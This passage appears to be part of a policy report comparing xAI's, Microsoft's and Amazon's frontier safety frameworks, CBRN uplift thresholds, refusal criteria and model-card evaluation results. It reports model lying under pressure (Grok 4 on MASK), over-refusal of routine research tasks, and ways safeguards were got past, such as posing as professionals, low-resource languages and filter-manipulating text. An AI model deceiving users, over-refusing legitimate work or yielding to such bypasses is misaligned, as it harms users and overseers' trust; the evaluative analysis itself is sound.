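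Unlike a capability threshold, the refusal criterion requires the same result of every model, whether or not the model knows anything dangerous, so xAI did not have to decide when Grok had become dangerous, or to whom. The advantage is that a company that underestimates its model's abilities still has to meet the criterion. The disadvantage is that the criterion doesn't get stricter as the model improves, although a single failure to refuse does more harm when the model can guide somebody through a difficult procedure than when it mostly repeats textbooks.

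xAI decided which queries to restrict by identifying what it calls critical steps, the points on the way to a biological or chemical weapon where an attacker is likely to get stuck. It identified them with four American organizations: SecureBio, the research organization RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, and NIST, the federal standards institute. Filters check conversations for these narrow topics, and the user gets a short refusal when a filter detects one. An attacker who needs to complete every step fails if the safeguards block any one of them.

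xAI's approach specifies most of what a novice-uplift tier specifies, except who is being helped. It covers biological and chemical weapons. xAI considered its models' nuclear and radiological risk acceptable, mainly because the sensitive information is secret and governments control the materials. The help that counts is "detailed information or substantial assistance". The rough baseline is information that is already easy to find, for example by an internet search, which Grok may provide. Help with any one critical step is enough, a much lower threshold than end-to-end enablement. xAI also wanted to block information that could "accelerate user learning", which fits a novice well but also applies to a professor. The main exception for particular people is for vetted users. xAI gave safety auditors as an example in the draft, and in August it added large enterprise customers under contract.

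xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is stricter on its face than Meta's example of safe responses to 80% of dangerous biology prompts, which allows unsafe answers to 1 in 5. But the companies use different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Meta also sets a separate minimum for systems under attack, whereas xAI did not specify whether its test includes attempts to get around the safeguards. Such attempts matter because users can try again. If each rephrasing of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user would have better than even odds after 14 attempts. In practice the chances are not independent. Some questions may fail every time and others may succeed on the first try, and a single percentage doesn't show which ones get through.

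Grok 4 without safeguards exceeded the draft's example limits on all six tests of biological and cyber knowledge, and xAI dropped all six limits. It also dropped four example limits on tests of a model's values, for which the Grok 4 card has no results. But it kept the draft's suggested limit of 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure, and made it a condition of deployment. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions. This doesn't prove that xAI picked its limits to suit the model, since the draft called them examples and they may never have applied to a model without safeguards. But a threshold is supposed to bind a company before it knows the results, and it can't do that if the company chooses it afterwards.

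### The versions of December 2025 and June 2026

On December 30, 2025, two days before California's new frontier AI law took effect, xAI renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and said that it complied with the law. xAI replaced its own figure of a hundred deaths with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, whose threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It kept the 1-in-20 criterion, the critical steps and the list of tests. It added that reviews before deployment would include assessing test results such as WMDP scores, but did not say which scores would be too high.

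xAI (2026) rewrote much of the framework for the version effective June 30, 2026, this time following a European Union code of practice. Before accepting a risk, the company now reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds a safety margin. The main text does not define the tiers. Nor does it list any benchmarks for weapons or mention 1 in 20, and xAI writes only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". Critical steps are still part of its strategy, but it no longer describes them.

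The new version is stricter in some respects. The old criterion was a condition for deployment, but xAI now promises to proceed with either development or deployment only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists human uplift studies among the methods it may use. These studies would measure help to actual people, although xAI does not specify what kind of people or how large an effect would count.

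A change in the wording about user requests could matter more to a novice-level attacker. Grok used to apply heightened safeguards to prompts that posed a foreseeable risk of mass violence. In the June version, it applies them to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. Somebody who hides their purpose, for example by pretending to be a student, may not trigger these safeguards unless the filters for dangerous topics catch the request.

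All four versions include the phrase about lowering the barrier to entry. In June xAI also came closer than before to naming a novice, when it wrote in its section on cyberattacks that current models reduce barriers for "less sophisticated actors" and may speed up the operations of well-resourced ones. The section on CBRN weapons refers only to "malicious actors", which could mean anyone from a novice to a state laboratory.

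### What the Grok model cards report

xAI's model cards, the reports it publishes about individual models, allow readers to follow the Virology Capabilities Test through several releases. After Grok 4 and 4.1 came xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The virology scores below are for models without safeguards.

| Model and date of card | Virology Capabilities Test | Refusals in biology and chemistry |
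|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 60% (71% in the consumer version) | No separate figure |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 61% | Filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries and 0% of chemistry queries |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 54% | "Almost all" direct requests refused; no figure |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 65.5% | 97.9% refused in biology, 96.7% in chemistry |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 67.4% | 100% refused in both |

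All five models scored far above the expert virologists' 22.1%. xAI acknowledged in the Grok 4.1 card that such human averages probably understate what specialists can do on questions close to their own work.

The small differences between models mean little because the test conditions changed. For Grok 4 and 4.1, xAI used only the questions without images, but it describes the test in the two latest cards as multimodal. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also gave Grok 4's score as 55% instead of the 60% it had previously reported, without explaining the difference. If the framework had set a limit of 58%, Grok 4 would have been above it in one card and below it in another.

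WMDP's problem is instead that every strong model gets most of the questions right, so the test can no longer distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. On the biology questions, Grok 4 scored 87%, Grok 4.20 91% and Grok 4.6 90%, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2% before xAI wrote its draft.

The frameworks and the cards also list different tests. xAI dropped LAB-Bench from the framework in August 2025, but it reappeared in the Grok 4.1 card and has been in every card since. BioLP-bench was still in the framework in April 2026, but the Grok 4.20 card has no result for it.

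The 1-in-20 criterion was in force from August 2025 until the June 2026 version replaced it. Of the cards for Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.20, only the one for Grok 4.1 has the figures needed to check whether a model met it. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries. The model could answer only the queries that the filter missed, so the system as a whole answered at most 3%, and Grok 4.1 passed, assuming that xAI used the same queries for the card as for the criterion. When testers added text designed to manipulate the filter, it missed 20% of biology queries and 12% of chemistry queries. The model may have refused many of these itself, but the card does not report how many, so it is unclear whether Grok 4.1 would have met the criterion under attack.

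Grok 4's card does report a result for refusals in general: the model answered 0% of a large set of requests for help with crimes. xAI later found that it had mistakenly tested only the English requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of them when it reasoned before responding and 5% when it did not. The criterion did not apply to these requests because they cover all sorts of crimes, but the results show how much a refusal rate depends on the choice of questions.

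Grok 4.5 and 4.6 would have met the criterion comfortably, although it was no longer in the framework's main text when SpaceXAI released them. In 2025 xAI reported that it had deployed filters for bioweapons across "all product surfaces", meaning every app and service through which people use Grok, but in the Grok 4.6 card SpaceXAI mentions filters only on "some deployment surfaces". SpaceXAI measured Grok 4.5's refusals with all safeguards switched on, so a user of a service without the filters might get more answers than that result suggests.

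### Below which threshold?

xAI was fairly direct about Grok 4's abilities in 2025. It named the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern and gave it as the reason for adding the filters. It also wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to creating bioweapons, and softened this to "may significantly lower" in the Grok 4.1 card. At the same time, xAI pointed out that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development and "not necessarily increased risk", because safeguards stand between the model and the user.

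The two cards from summer 2026 treat similar abilities differently. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", and places Grok 4.6 below the framework's safety thresholds. For these thresholds, the Grok 4.6 card refers readers to the June framework, whose main text contains none. The company may have them in an internal document. If so, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed them, though the Seoul commitments were meant to make that possible.

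The cards allow a rough inference about the threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test. SpaceXAI treats the test as a safety-threshold evaluation, and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, so if the test has a threshold of its own, it must be higher than that. Such a threshold would be more than four times the example in the 2025 draft and over three times what expert virologists score.

SpaceXAI concludes that both models offer "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor." This is the clearest description of a person in any of xAI's documents on biological weapons, and the person is not a novice. A trained microbiologist already knows much of what a model can explain, so limited uplift for the expert is compatible with large uplift for the novice. The conclusion is also somewhat surprising, since trained virologists get more than three-quarters of the test questions wrong and Grok 4.6 gets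 two-thirds right. Perhaps SpaceXAI believes that right answers on a test don't translate into progress in a laboratory, but it offers no evidence for this, and the biology sections of the two cards contain no uplift study.

SpaceXAI launched a stronger model, Grok 4.7, a month later. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it uses a new, larger base model and has the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date".

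### How much does a refusal rate depend on the questions?

Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry query in the developer's own tests, but it refused fewer in a test published on September 1, 2026 by LatchBio, an independent evaluator. LatchBio built 46 tasks that look like ordinary biological research but conceal a hazard, for example in a mislabeled file. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of them. It failed to refuse about 41%, roughly eight times what the old criterion allowed for restricted queries.

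The comparison is a little unfair to Grok. LatchBio's tasks were much harder to recognize as hazardous than direct questions, and no other model that LatchBio tested was better at refusing hazardous tasks while still completing routine work. But an attacker has every reason to disguise a request. The result suggests that a company can meet almost any refusal criterion if its test questions are obvious enough, so the number means little unless outsiders know what the questions are like. xAI has good reason not to publish its restricted queries, and it hasn't, because a list of dangerous questions could help an attacker. But an independent organization could run the test and publish the result.

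Grok 4.6 also completed only 64.8% of the routine tasks. SpaceXAI considers refusing legitimate research a risk "equally serious" to aiding malicious use, but the 1-in-20 criterion set no limit on how many harmless queries a system could refuse, even though xAI's internal test included such queries.

### Are numbers better than a named novice?

The best argument for numeric limits is that outsiders can use them to embarrass a company. xAI published an example limit of 15%, so any reader can see that Grok 4 scored four times as much. Readers can't make a similar comparison when a policy rules out "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds, because the company decides what is significant. Numbers also make it easier to compare companies that use the same test. TakeoverBench chose the Virology Capabilities Test partly because the major developers share it through the Frontier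 Model Forum.

These advantages depend on the number being public, checkable and fixed in advance, and none of xAI's numbers met all three conditions. The draft's limits were public, but xAI had not settled on them or made clear what they applied to. The refusal criterion was a firm number on a private test, and xAI adopted it after releasing Grok 4. The thresholds in the 2026 cards, if they exist, are neither public nor checkable.

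Companies can easily revise both numbers and words, but the effect of a change in wording can be harder to see. xAI reserved the right to change its numbers from the start, though it promised to make material changes public. When a limit of 15% or a rate of 1 in 20 disappears, anyone who compares the two versions will notice. Google replaced "non-expert" with "low to medium resourced actors", and it takes a close reading to work out whether that made its threshold stricter or looser.

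The more serious objection is that xAI never said how its numbers related to harm. It did not explain why a score of 15% in virology would be acceptable and 30% would not, or how many attacks a 5% answer rate might make possible. Without such an explanation, a company has no principled reason to keep a number once it becomes inconvenient. A description of a novice provides part of the explanation by identifying the people the threshold is meant to keep away from weapons. If the test can predict when those people start to get real help, the company could defend a score as marking that point, and would have to give a reason for raising it.

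## Which actor does Microsoft name at each of its four risk levels?

Unlike xAI, Microsoft describes the people it wants to keep away from weapons, but only in an appendix. The main text of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) refers to "significant capability uplift to an actor" who wants to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon. Appendix I instead distinguishes people at three levels of skill, and sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. Extra safeguards become mandatory at the high level, which covers experts and "medium-skilled" people, such as those with a science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) education. The "low-skilled actor" appears only at the critical level.

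Microsoft published the framework in February 2025 and revised it in February 2026 without changing the wording of the CBRN levels. OpenAI later gave the same title to a separate document for regulators.

### From low to critical

| Level | Who receives help | What the model adds | Weapon | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nobody specified | No response, or "information that is already publicly available" | Any CBRN | Allowed under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules |
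| Medium | An "existing expert" with PhD-level education in a related field | "Some assistance" with development | Known | Allowed under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules |
| High | An expert with PhD-level education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering it | Novel | Further review and mitigations required |
| High | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering it | Known | Further review and mitigations required |
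| Critical | An expert | "Meaningful uplift" in developing it | Novel and "highly dangerous" | Further review and mitigations required |
| Critical | A "low-skilled actor" | "Significantly lowers the barriers" to developing and delivering it | Known | Further review and mitigations required |

A model reaches the high or critical level if it meets either of that level's two descriptions. Microsoft's high level closely resembles OpenAI's original high level from December 2023, but it still includes experts, whom OpenAI removed from its own in 2025.

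Microsoft does not quantify "some", "meaningful" or "significantly". It prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible and because the assessment of frontier risks is still at an early stage. A model that improves a person's ability to develop and deliver a weapon can reach the high level even if it doesn't help with every step and the person would probably still fail. Amazon's single threshold, by contrast, requires that the person can "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

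The levels leave a gap for experts working with known weapons. Medium covers "some assistance" to these experts, and high covers experts only if the weapon is novel. Suppose a model gives a trained virologist a great deal of help with a known pathogen, but its answers are too technical for anyone else to use. On a literal reading of the appendix, this model would rate no higher than medium, so Microsoft could release it under its ordinary rules. Meta would probably rate the same model high under CB 2, which covers high-skilled actors.

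### Does the novice mark the first level that triggers safeguards?

A civil engineer who has never worked in a biology lab is a novice in Anthropic's sense but a medium-skilled actor in Microsoft's framework. For people like this, Microsoft's extra safeguards start at about the same point as those of the leading developers, although Microsoft doesn't use the word "novice". But Microsoft's term "STEM education" is vague and could mean anything from science classes at school to a master's degree. If it means a master's degree, the threshold is lower, because better-trained people can make use of a weaker model.

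Microsoft first names people without any technical education at the critical level, one level above the trigger. But a model that can guide someone with no training through making a weapon can nearly always guide a science graduate too, so Microsoft should already have rated it high.

The exception arises because Microsoft defines the critical level by how far a model lowers barriers, without requiring that a low-skilled person then have a realistic chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a beginner's chance of making a weapon from 0.01% to 1%, and a science graduate's from 5% to 6%. Each gains about one percentage point, but the beginner's chance has grown a hundredfold and the graduate's by only a fifth. If Microsoft measures uplift as a ratio, the model could reach the critical level through its effect on the beginner without reaching the high level through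 its effect on the graduate. Microsoft presumably doesn't intend this, since it presents the levels as an ascending scale, but it doesn't specify which measure it uses.

### How Microsoft arrives at a level

Microsoft first tests its most advanced models for "leading indicators", using benchmarks of six general skills: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. None of these skills is specific to weapons. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so Microsoft has to replace benchmarks as scores rise. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning for now and intends to test for dangerous capabilities more directly as evaluations improve.

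If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft tests it more deeply for high or critical weapons capabilities. The testers try to bring out the model's full capabilities, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for the task) or connecting it to tools. They are supposed to match the resources available to the actors in the relevant threat model. The choice of actor therefore affects the test, because a well-funded laboratory can adapt a model in ways that a lone beginner cannot.

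Microsoft then considers the wider risk, including safeguards in the surrounding system and social or institutional obstacles to an attack. It also compares the model's help with "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. This baseline rises over time, so Microsoft has a reason to give its model a lower risk rating if a freely downloadable model already gives a science graduate most of the same help.

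The procedure's weak point is its use of general ability to decide which models get the deeper assessment. In 2025, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six skills, or better than frontier performance in most of them. A model that merely equaled the best existing models would not meet this definition. But if those models can already help novices, an equally good one probably can too, and Microsoft could release it without testing for that. The leading developers have placed models well short of the frontier, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in their weapons tiers.

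Another reason for caution is that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings", as Microsoft acknowledged in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it submitted to the OECD that April.

### What do high and critical require?

Every model that enters the leading-indicator assessment gets baseline security. At the high level, Microsoft adds protection against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. Its examples include encrypting the model's weights, restricting access to them, and having testers simulate attempts to steal them. Critical models get the strongest protection, which will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network holding the weights. Microsoft admits that these practices still need work.

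At both levels, Microsoft must apply safeguards, reassess the model and reduce its risk to low or medium before release. If it cannot, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. Microsoft retained this promise in 2026, whereas Meta loosened its equivalent two months later.

Putting the low-skilled actor at critical rather than high therefore affects how well Microsoft guards the weights but has little effect on whether it releases the model. This makes some sense, because a thief can remove a stolen model's refusals and pass it on to anyone, and theft is most dangerous when the recipients need no training to use the model.

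Microsoft reassesses a model's risk after adding safeguards. Its low level includes a model that "does not respond" to weapons queries, so a model that was critical before safeguards can become low risk by refusing reliably. The scale therefore works as a capability threshold before safeguards and more like a refusal criterion afterwards, though without a number like Meta's or xAI's. The staff who recommend a release must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. Executive officers or their delegates then decide.

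### The revision of February 2026

The 2026 version of Microsoft's framework repeats word for word the general definition of CBRN uplift and the four levels in Appendix I. The changes that matter for weapons are in which models Microsoft assesses, how often, and on what basis.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN levels | Low, medium, high, critical | Identical wording |
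| Models that enter the assessment | Those that Microsoft optimizes for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those subject to frontier model rules in the European Union, California or New York, and heavily fine-tuned models |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Performance beyond the existing frontier | Not defined |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |
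| Wider risk | Informs the rating | "May also inform" the rating |
| Risk modeling | Brief reference to threat models | Specific scenarios, threat actors and technical bottlenecks, with advice from outside experts |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

In its change log, Microsoft attributes the revision mainly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act. It added two other risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but has not yet given them levels. It aligned the range of models covered with the laws, and the schedule for repeating deeper assessments with "emerging industry standards". Microsoft did not change the CBRN levels, so it gave no reason for keeping them.

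Dropping the definition of frontier capabilities could make the framework stricter or looser. Microsoft can now send a model that only equals its rivals to the deeper assessment, but no stated threshold requires it to do so. The new wording on wider risk could also have either effect. If Microsoft leaves the wider risk aside, a high test result is harder to discount by pointing to open-weight models. If it considers the wider risk only when a rating seems too high, a high result becomes easier to discount. Neither change appears specifically in the log, so both seem to fall under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, warns more generally that without change logs and justifications, outsiders struggle to distinguish a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

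The less frequent reassessment is easier to judge. People may find better ways of using a model even if its weights stay the same, and a test run at launch would miss those improvements. Microsoft still checks the leading indicators every six months, which should catch some of these improvements, but those tests measure general skills. Microsoft also gives a new ability to fine-tune a deployed model as an example of a change that requires another deeper assessment.

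Under the new passage on risk modeling, Microsoft now selects particular threat actors and the technical bottlenecks they face, and uses the bottlenecks to rule out some scenarios early. This might eventually clarify which actors Microsoft has in mind, but the main text does not identify them, so they still appear only in Appendix I. Microsoft does not appear to have published a later version as of early December 2026. Its own schedule requires it to consider improvements again by February 2027.

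### Has Microsoft rated its own models?

Microsoft does not appear to have published a CBRN risk level for any of its own models. In the risk classification section of its 2025 report to the OECD, Microsoft explained which levels allow deployment but did not assign one to a model. The fullest safety results are in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model it introduced in June. They measure how the model responds to dangerous requests, but not how much an answer would help the person who got it.

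For this test, Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, combined how often a model responds safely to sensitive requests with how often it helps with harmless ones. It compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories of harm. CBRN was among the three categories where MAI-Thinking-1 showed the largest gains over Sonnet 4.6. The test penalizes a model that refuses everything, which Meta's and xAI's refusal criteria do not. Like those criteria, it does not measure what the model knows about weapons.

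The technical report calls structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to that report for safety results, and Microsoft's catalog page for the model gives no risk level either.

Leaving out the uplift tests may have been consistent with the framework, because the model may have been too small to enter the assessment. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, which uses about 35 billion parameters at a time, on some 33.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, one-fourteenth of the 2025 framework's automatic trigger. It is also below 10²⁵, the figure Microsoft now assumes for another developer's frontier model when it does not know the real one. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model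 practiced solving problems, would add to the total.

Even if the model did enter the process, it might have gone no further because of its general scores. Microsoft AI acknowledges that the model "does not lead the field". It scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, against 92.8% for GPT-5.4, and was further behind on a test of computer terminal work. These results would hardly count as frontier capabilities under the 2025 definition.

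But they don't establish that the model is safe in a novice's hands. Microsoft has promised to publish each model's risk classification but has not done so here, so a reader can't tell whether it rated MAI-Thinking-1 low risk, medium risk, or not at all.

Attacks on the model's safeguards give some idea of how easily a user could get past them. Microsoft AI built about 9,500 prompts covering many kinds of harm. Simple rewordings succeeded 4.4% of the time. Attacks that adapted to the model or continued over several turns succeeded 26.8% of the time, about as often as against Sonnet 4.6. In separate tests, people repeatedly got the model to break its rules by posing as qualified professionals, which requires no real expertise. Independent testers obtained content in languages such as Yoruba and Burmese that the model reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI then added training data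 in the affected languages, which closed much of the gap.

Microsoft has gone further in testing for cyber risks. *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the card for a security model released in July, reports that Microsoft's red team tested for malware generation, discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure and complete exploits. These are much more direct indicators than the six general skills in the framework. Microsoft also trained the model to "forget" content that could help with weapons development. If this worked, it reduced the capability itself, but the card contains no CBRN result to confirm this. The card also doesn't place the model on the framework's scale for cyberattacks.

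Microsoft's newer models are closer to the frontier. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft AI announced MAI Code 2, which reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*). Advanced software engineering is one of the six leading indicators, so MAI Code 2 is a stronger candidate than MAI-Thinking-1 for the deeper assessment, in which Microsoft would have to decide whether the model helps a medium-skilled actor.

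## Does Amazon's single threshold set a low bar or a high one?

Amazon's threshold is a high bar. Microsoft sorts models into four levels of CBRN risk, but Amazon has a single threshold, which a model crosses only if its instruction would let a novice make a weapon and use it with reliable results. A model that helps a novice a great deal but doesn't make success likely stays below the threshold. Amazon published the threshold in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. It has since tested two of its Nova models and concluded that each was safe to release.

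### What the threshold requires

Amazon states the threshold in one sentence. Some of its phrases make the threshold harder to cross, and others make it easier.

| Phrase | What it requires | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| "expert-level, interactive instruction" | The model teaches as an expert would and responds to the user's questions | Raises it |
| "material uplift" | The help goes well beyond public research and tools | Raises it, possibly more each year |
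| "non-subject matter expert" | The person is not an expert in the weapon's field | Lowers it |
| "reliably produce and deploy" | The person can complete the whole pathway dependably | Raises it a great deal |
| "a CBRN weapon" | The weapon is of any of the four kinds and of any size | Lowers it |

Amazon's threshold refers to a novice, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do and Google's did until September 2025, but it does not specify the person's education. Amazon was more precise about cyberattacks, where its threshold gives the example of someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the field. A "non-subject matter expert" could be someone who left school at 16 or a chemist with a doctorate who has never worked with pathogens. On a literal reading, a model crosses the threshold if it enables either of them, and the chemist needs much less help. This part of the threshold could therefore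 apply earlier than one written around science graduates, provided that Amazon tests its models with people like the chemist.

The threshold also covers a wide range of weapons. Amazon sets no minimum number of casualties, so a crude device that injured a handful of people would count. The uplift condition excludes many such devices, because a model adds little if a novice could already make the device from public instructions.

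The baseline for that condition is "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Amazon does not specify whether existing tools include other companies' AI models. If they do, the baseline rises over time, as it does in Microsoft's framework.

The word "instruction" suggests a model that teaches, such as a chatbot that answers follow-up questions and works out why an experiment failed. The word is less apt for an agent that does part of the work itself, for instance by running design software, because the user could then succeed without learning much. Amazon may well intend to include this kind of help, but the sentence does not clearly cover it.

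"Reliably produce and deploy" is the most demanding phrase in Amazon's threshold. Anthropic's tier also covers both making and deploying a weapon, but a model meets it by helping significantly, and a person can receive significant help and still fail. Meta's "uniquely enable" was a comparable requirement in 2025, but it applied only to the decision to stop development. Amazon has only one threshold, which a model meets by enabling the whole process from production to deployment.

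Amazon doesn't say what success rate it would call reliable, but almost any rate would make the threshold hard to cross. If an attack has five stages and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For an 80% chance of completing the whole attack, the novice would need about a 96% chance at every stage. Even a 50% chance overall would require about 87% at each stage.

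### What the threshold leaves out

Amazon's framework sets no additional requirements for a model that falls just short of the threshold. Amazon routinely filters prompts and answers and trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. It also plans to evaluate the safeguards of every frontier model before deployment, but it sets no standard that those safeguards must meet if the model is below the threshold.

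A single threshold makes testing mistakes matter more. Google's lower tier and Microsoft's high level require safeguards before a model reaches the most serious level, so a model that evaluators underestimate by one step may still get some. If Amazon's evaluators wrongly conclude that a model slightly over the threshold is under it, the framework requires no more safeguards for that model than for a harmless one.

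The threshold also leaves out help to experts, which Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks both cover to some extent. A model that helped only trained virologists would not cross it, however dangerous the pathogen they made. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research mentions "enhanced CBRN weapons", but only as something that AI systems that could replace human AI researchers might accelerate.

One argument for focusing on novices is that a model able to guide a novice through a whole attack can almost certainly help an expert too, and the same filters would hinder both. But experts can benefit from weaker models, so models may help them considerably for a long time before any model reaches Amazon's threshold.

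Amazon has no tier above its single threshold, so a model that barely crosses it and one that could guide almost anyone to a pandemic virus would face the same written requirements. Microsoft, by contrast, requires stronger protection of a model's weights at its critical risk level than at its high one.

### What Amazon does when a model crosses it

Amazon promises not to deploy a model that reaches the threshold until it has appropriate safeguards. The company first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to establish the most that the model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections are adequate. The testers report any model over the threshold to the senior vice president responsible for its development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

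Amazon's example of an adequate safeguard is one that prevents "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally might be tolerable. One argument for tolerating this is that interactive instruction takes a long series of useful answers, and a novice who gets only some of them may never finish. But Amazon gives no figure for how often a safeguard may fail, whereas Meta gives an example figure and xAI had one until June 2026.

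It is also unclear how much would change in practice if a model crossed the threshold. Amazon already uses the safety measures it lists, which include removing dangerous material from training data, filtering, making models resistant to malicious fine-tuning, and fixing reported jailbreaks. Its security measures also build on existing ones, such as encrypted storage and hardware security keys for staff. The main additions would be the review by senior leaders and a test of whether the measures are good enough for this particular danger.

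Amazon promises to hold back the release but, unlike Microsoft, does not promise to pause development, although the Seoul commitments cover both.

### Nova Premier: 120 questions and three experts

Amazon published its first evaluation in July 2025, when Nova Premier was its most capable model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) begins with four automated tests that also appear in xAI's documents or belong to the same series as tests that do. The next evaluation, of Nova 2.0 Lite, repeated these and added the Virology Capabilities Test. The table gives the scores from both evaluations.

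| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology (1,273 questions) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry (408 questions) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench (800 samples from 11 protocols) | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova Premier scored little higher than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on tests of knowledge, but it scored much higher on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which is closer to what a novice would need. Krishna and colleagues pointed out that its scores for hazardous knowledge were typical of frontier models, but that comparison doesn't show that the scores are safe.

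For the human part of the evaluation, Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses CBRN risks. Nemesys chose 120 prompts that it considered indicators of uplift, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems. It left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Krishna and colleagues put the rate of such failures at 61%. The direct answers were highly accurate, averaging 8.7, but less complete, at 6.6. Their safety risk averaged 4.2, where lower is safer.

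From this, Nemesys concluded that the model "routinely displayed" a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats. The conclusion makes sense because Amazon's threshold has several conditions. Accurate answers are evidence that a model meets one of them, expert-level instruction, but it can do so without meeting the others. The lower score for completeness is some reason to think this model did not meet them, since a novice may not notice a missing step.

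The evidence is still limited. The experts scored individual responses, while the threshold concerns interactive instruction, in which a user can ask for whatever the last answer omitted. A completeness score of 6.6 for one answer is therefore weak evidence of how complete a whole conversation would be. The 120 prompts covered only biology, but the threshold also applies to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

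As far as the published account shows, no novices took part. Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods, but the CBRN results include no group working with the model and no control group working without it. The prompts were "uplift indicators" only in the sense that good answers might be useful to someone. The experts judged the quality of the answers, but nobody measured what a novice could do with them.

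A maximal capability evaluation is supposed to find the limits of what a model can do, but Amazon's CBRN test missed some of the model's capability because the model refused or deflected a third of the questions. METR reviewed the same model's ability to do AI research, found that content filters had been running during some of those tests, and recommended repeating them with the safeguards off. If the CBRN test was instead a check on the safeguards, the result was poor, because the model answered most of the questions that experts thought it should refuse. Amazon could still release the model, because the threshold concerns capability and the model had not reached it.

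Krishna and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits, describing the study as a "limited exploratory analysis" and promising more rigorous analyses with larger sets of prompts and more expert reviewers. Amazon was less careful that November, when it cited the Nova Premier tests in its report to the OECD as an example of "comprehensive assessments" that help its models remain within safety thresholds.

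### Nova 2.0 Lite: nearly 800 participants

Amazon kept its promise of a more rigorous study. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) reported an uplift study by Nemesys that had nearly 800 participants and covered all four kinds of weapon.

The automated tests gave little sign of greater danger. Nova 2.0 Lite did about as well as Nova Premier on most of them and somewhat better in chemistry. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was above the experts' average but less than half of Grok 4's. The evaluators also showed the model pictures of 105 chemical structures, some dangerous and some safe, to see whether it recognized them and refused when it should. Its accuracy was between those of the two earlier models, and it handled dangerous requests more safely than Nova Premier.

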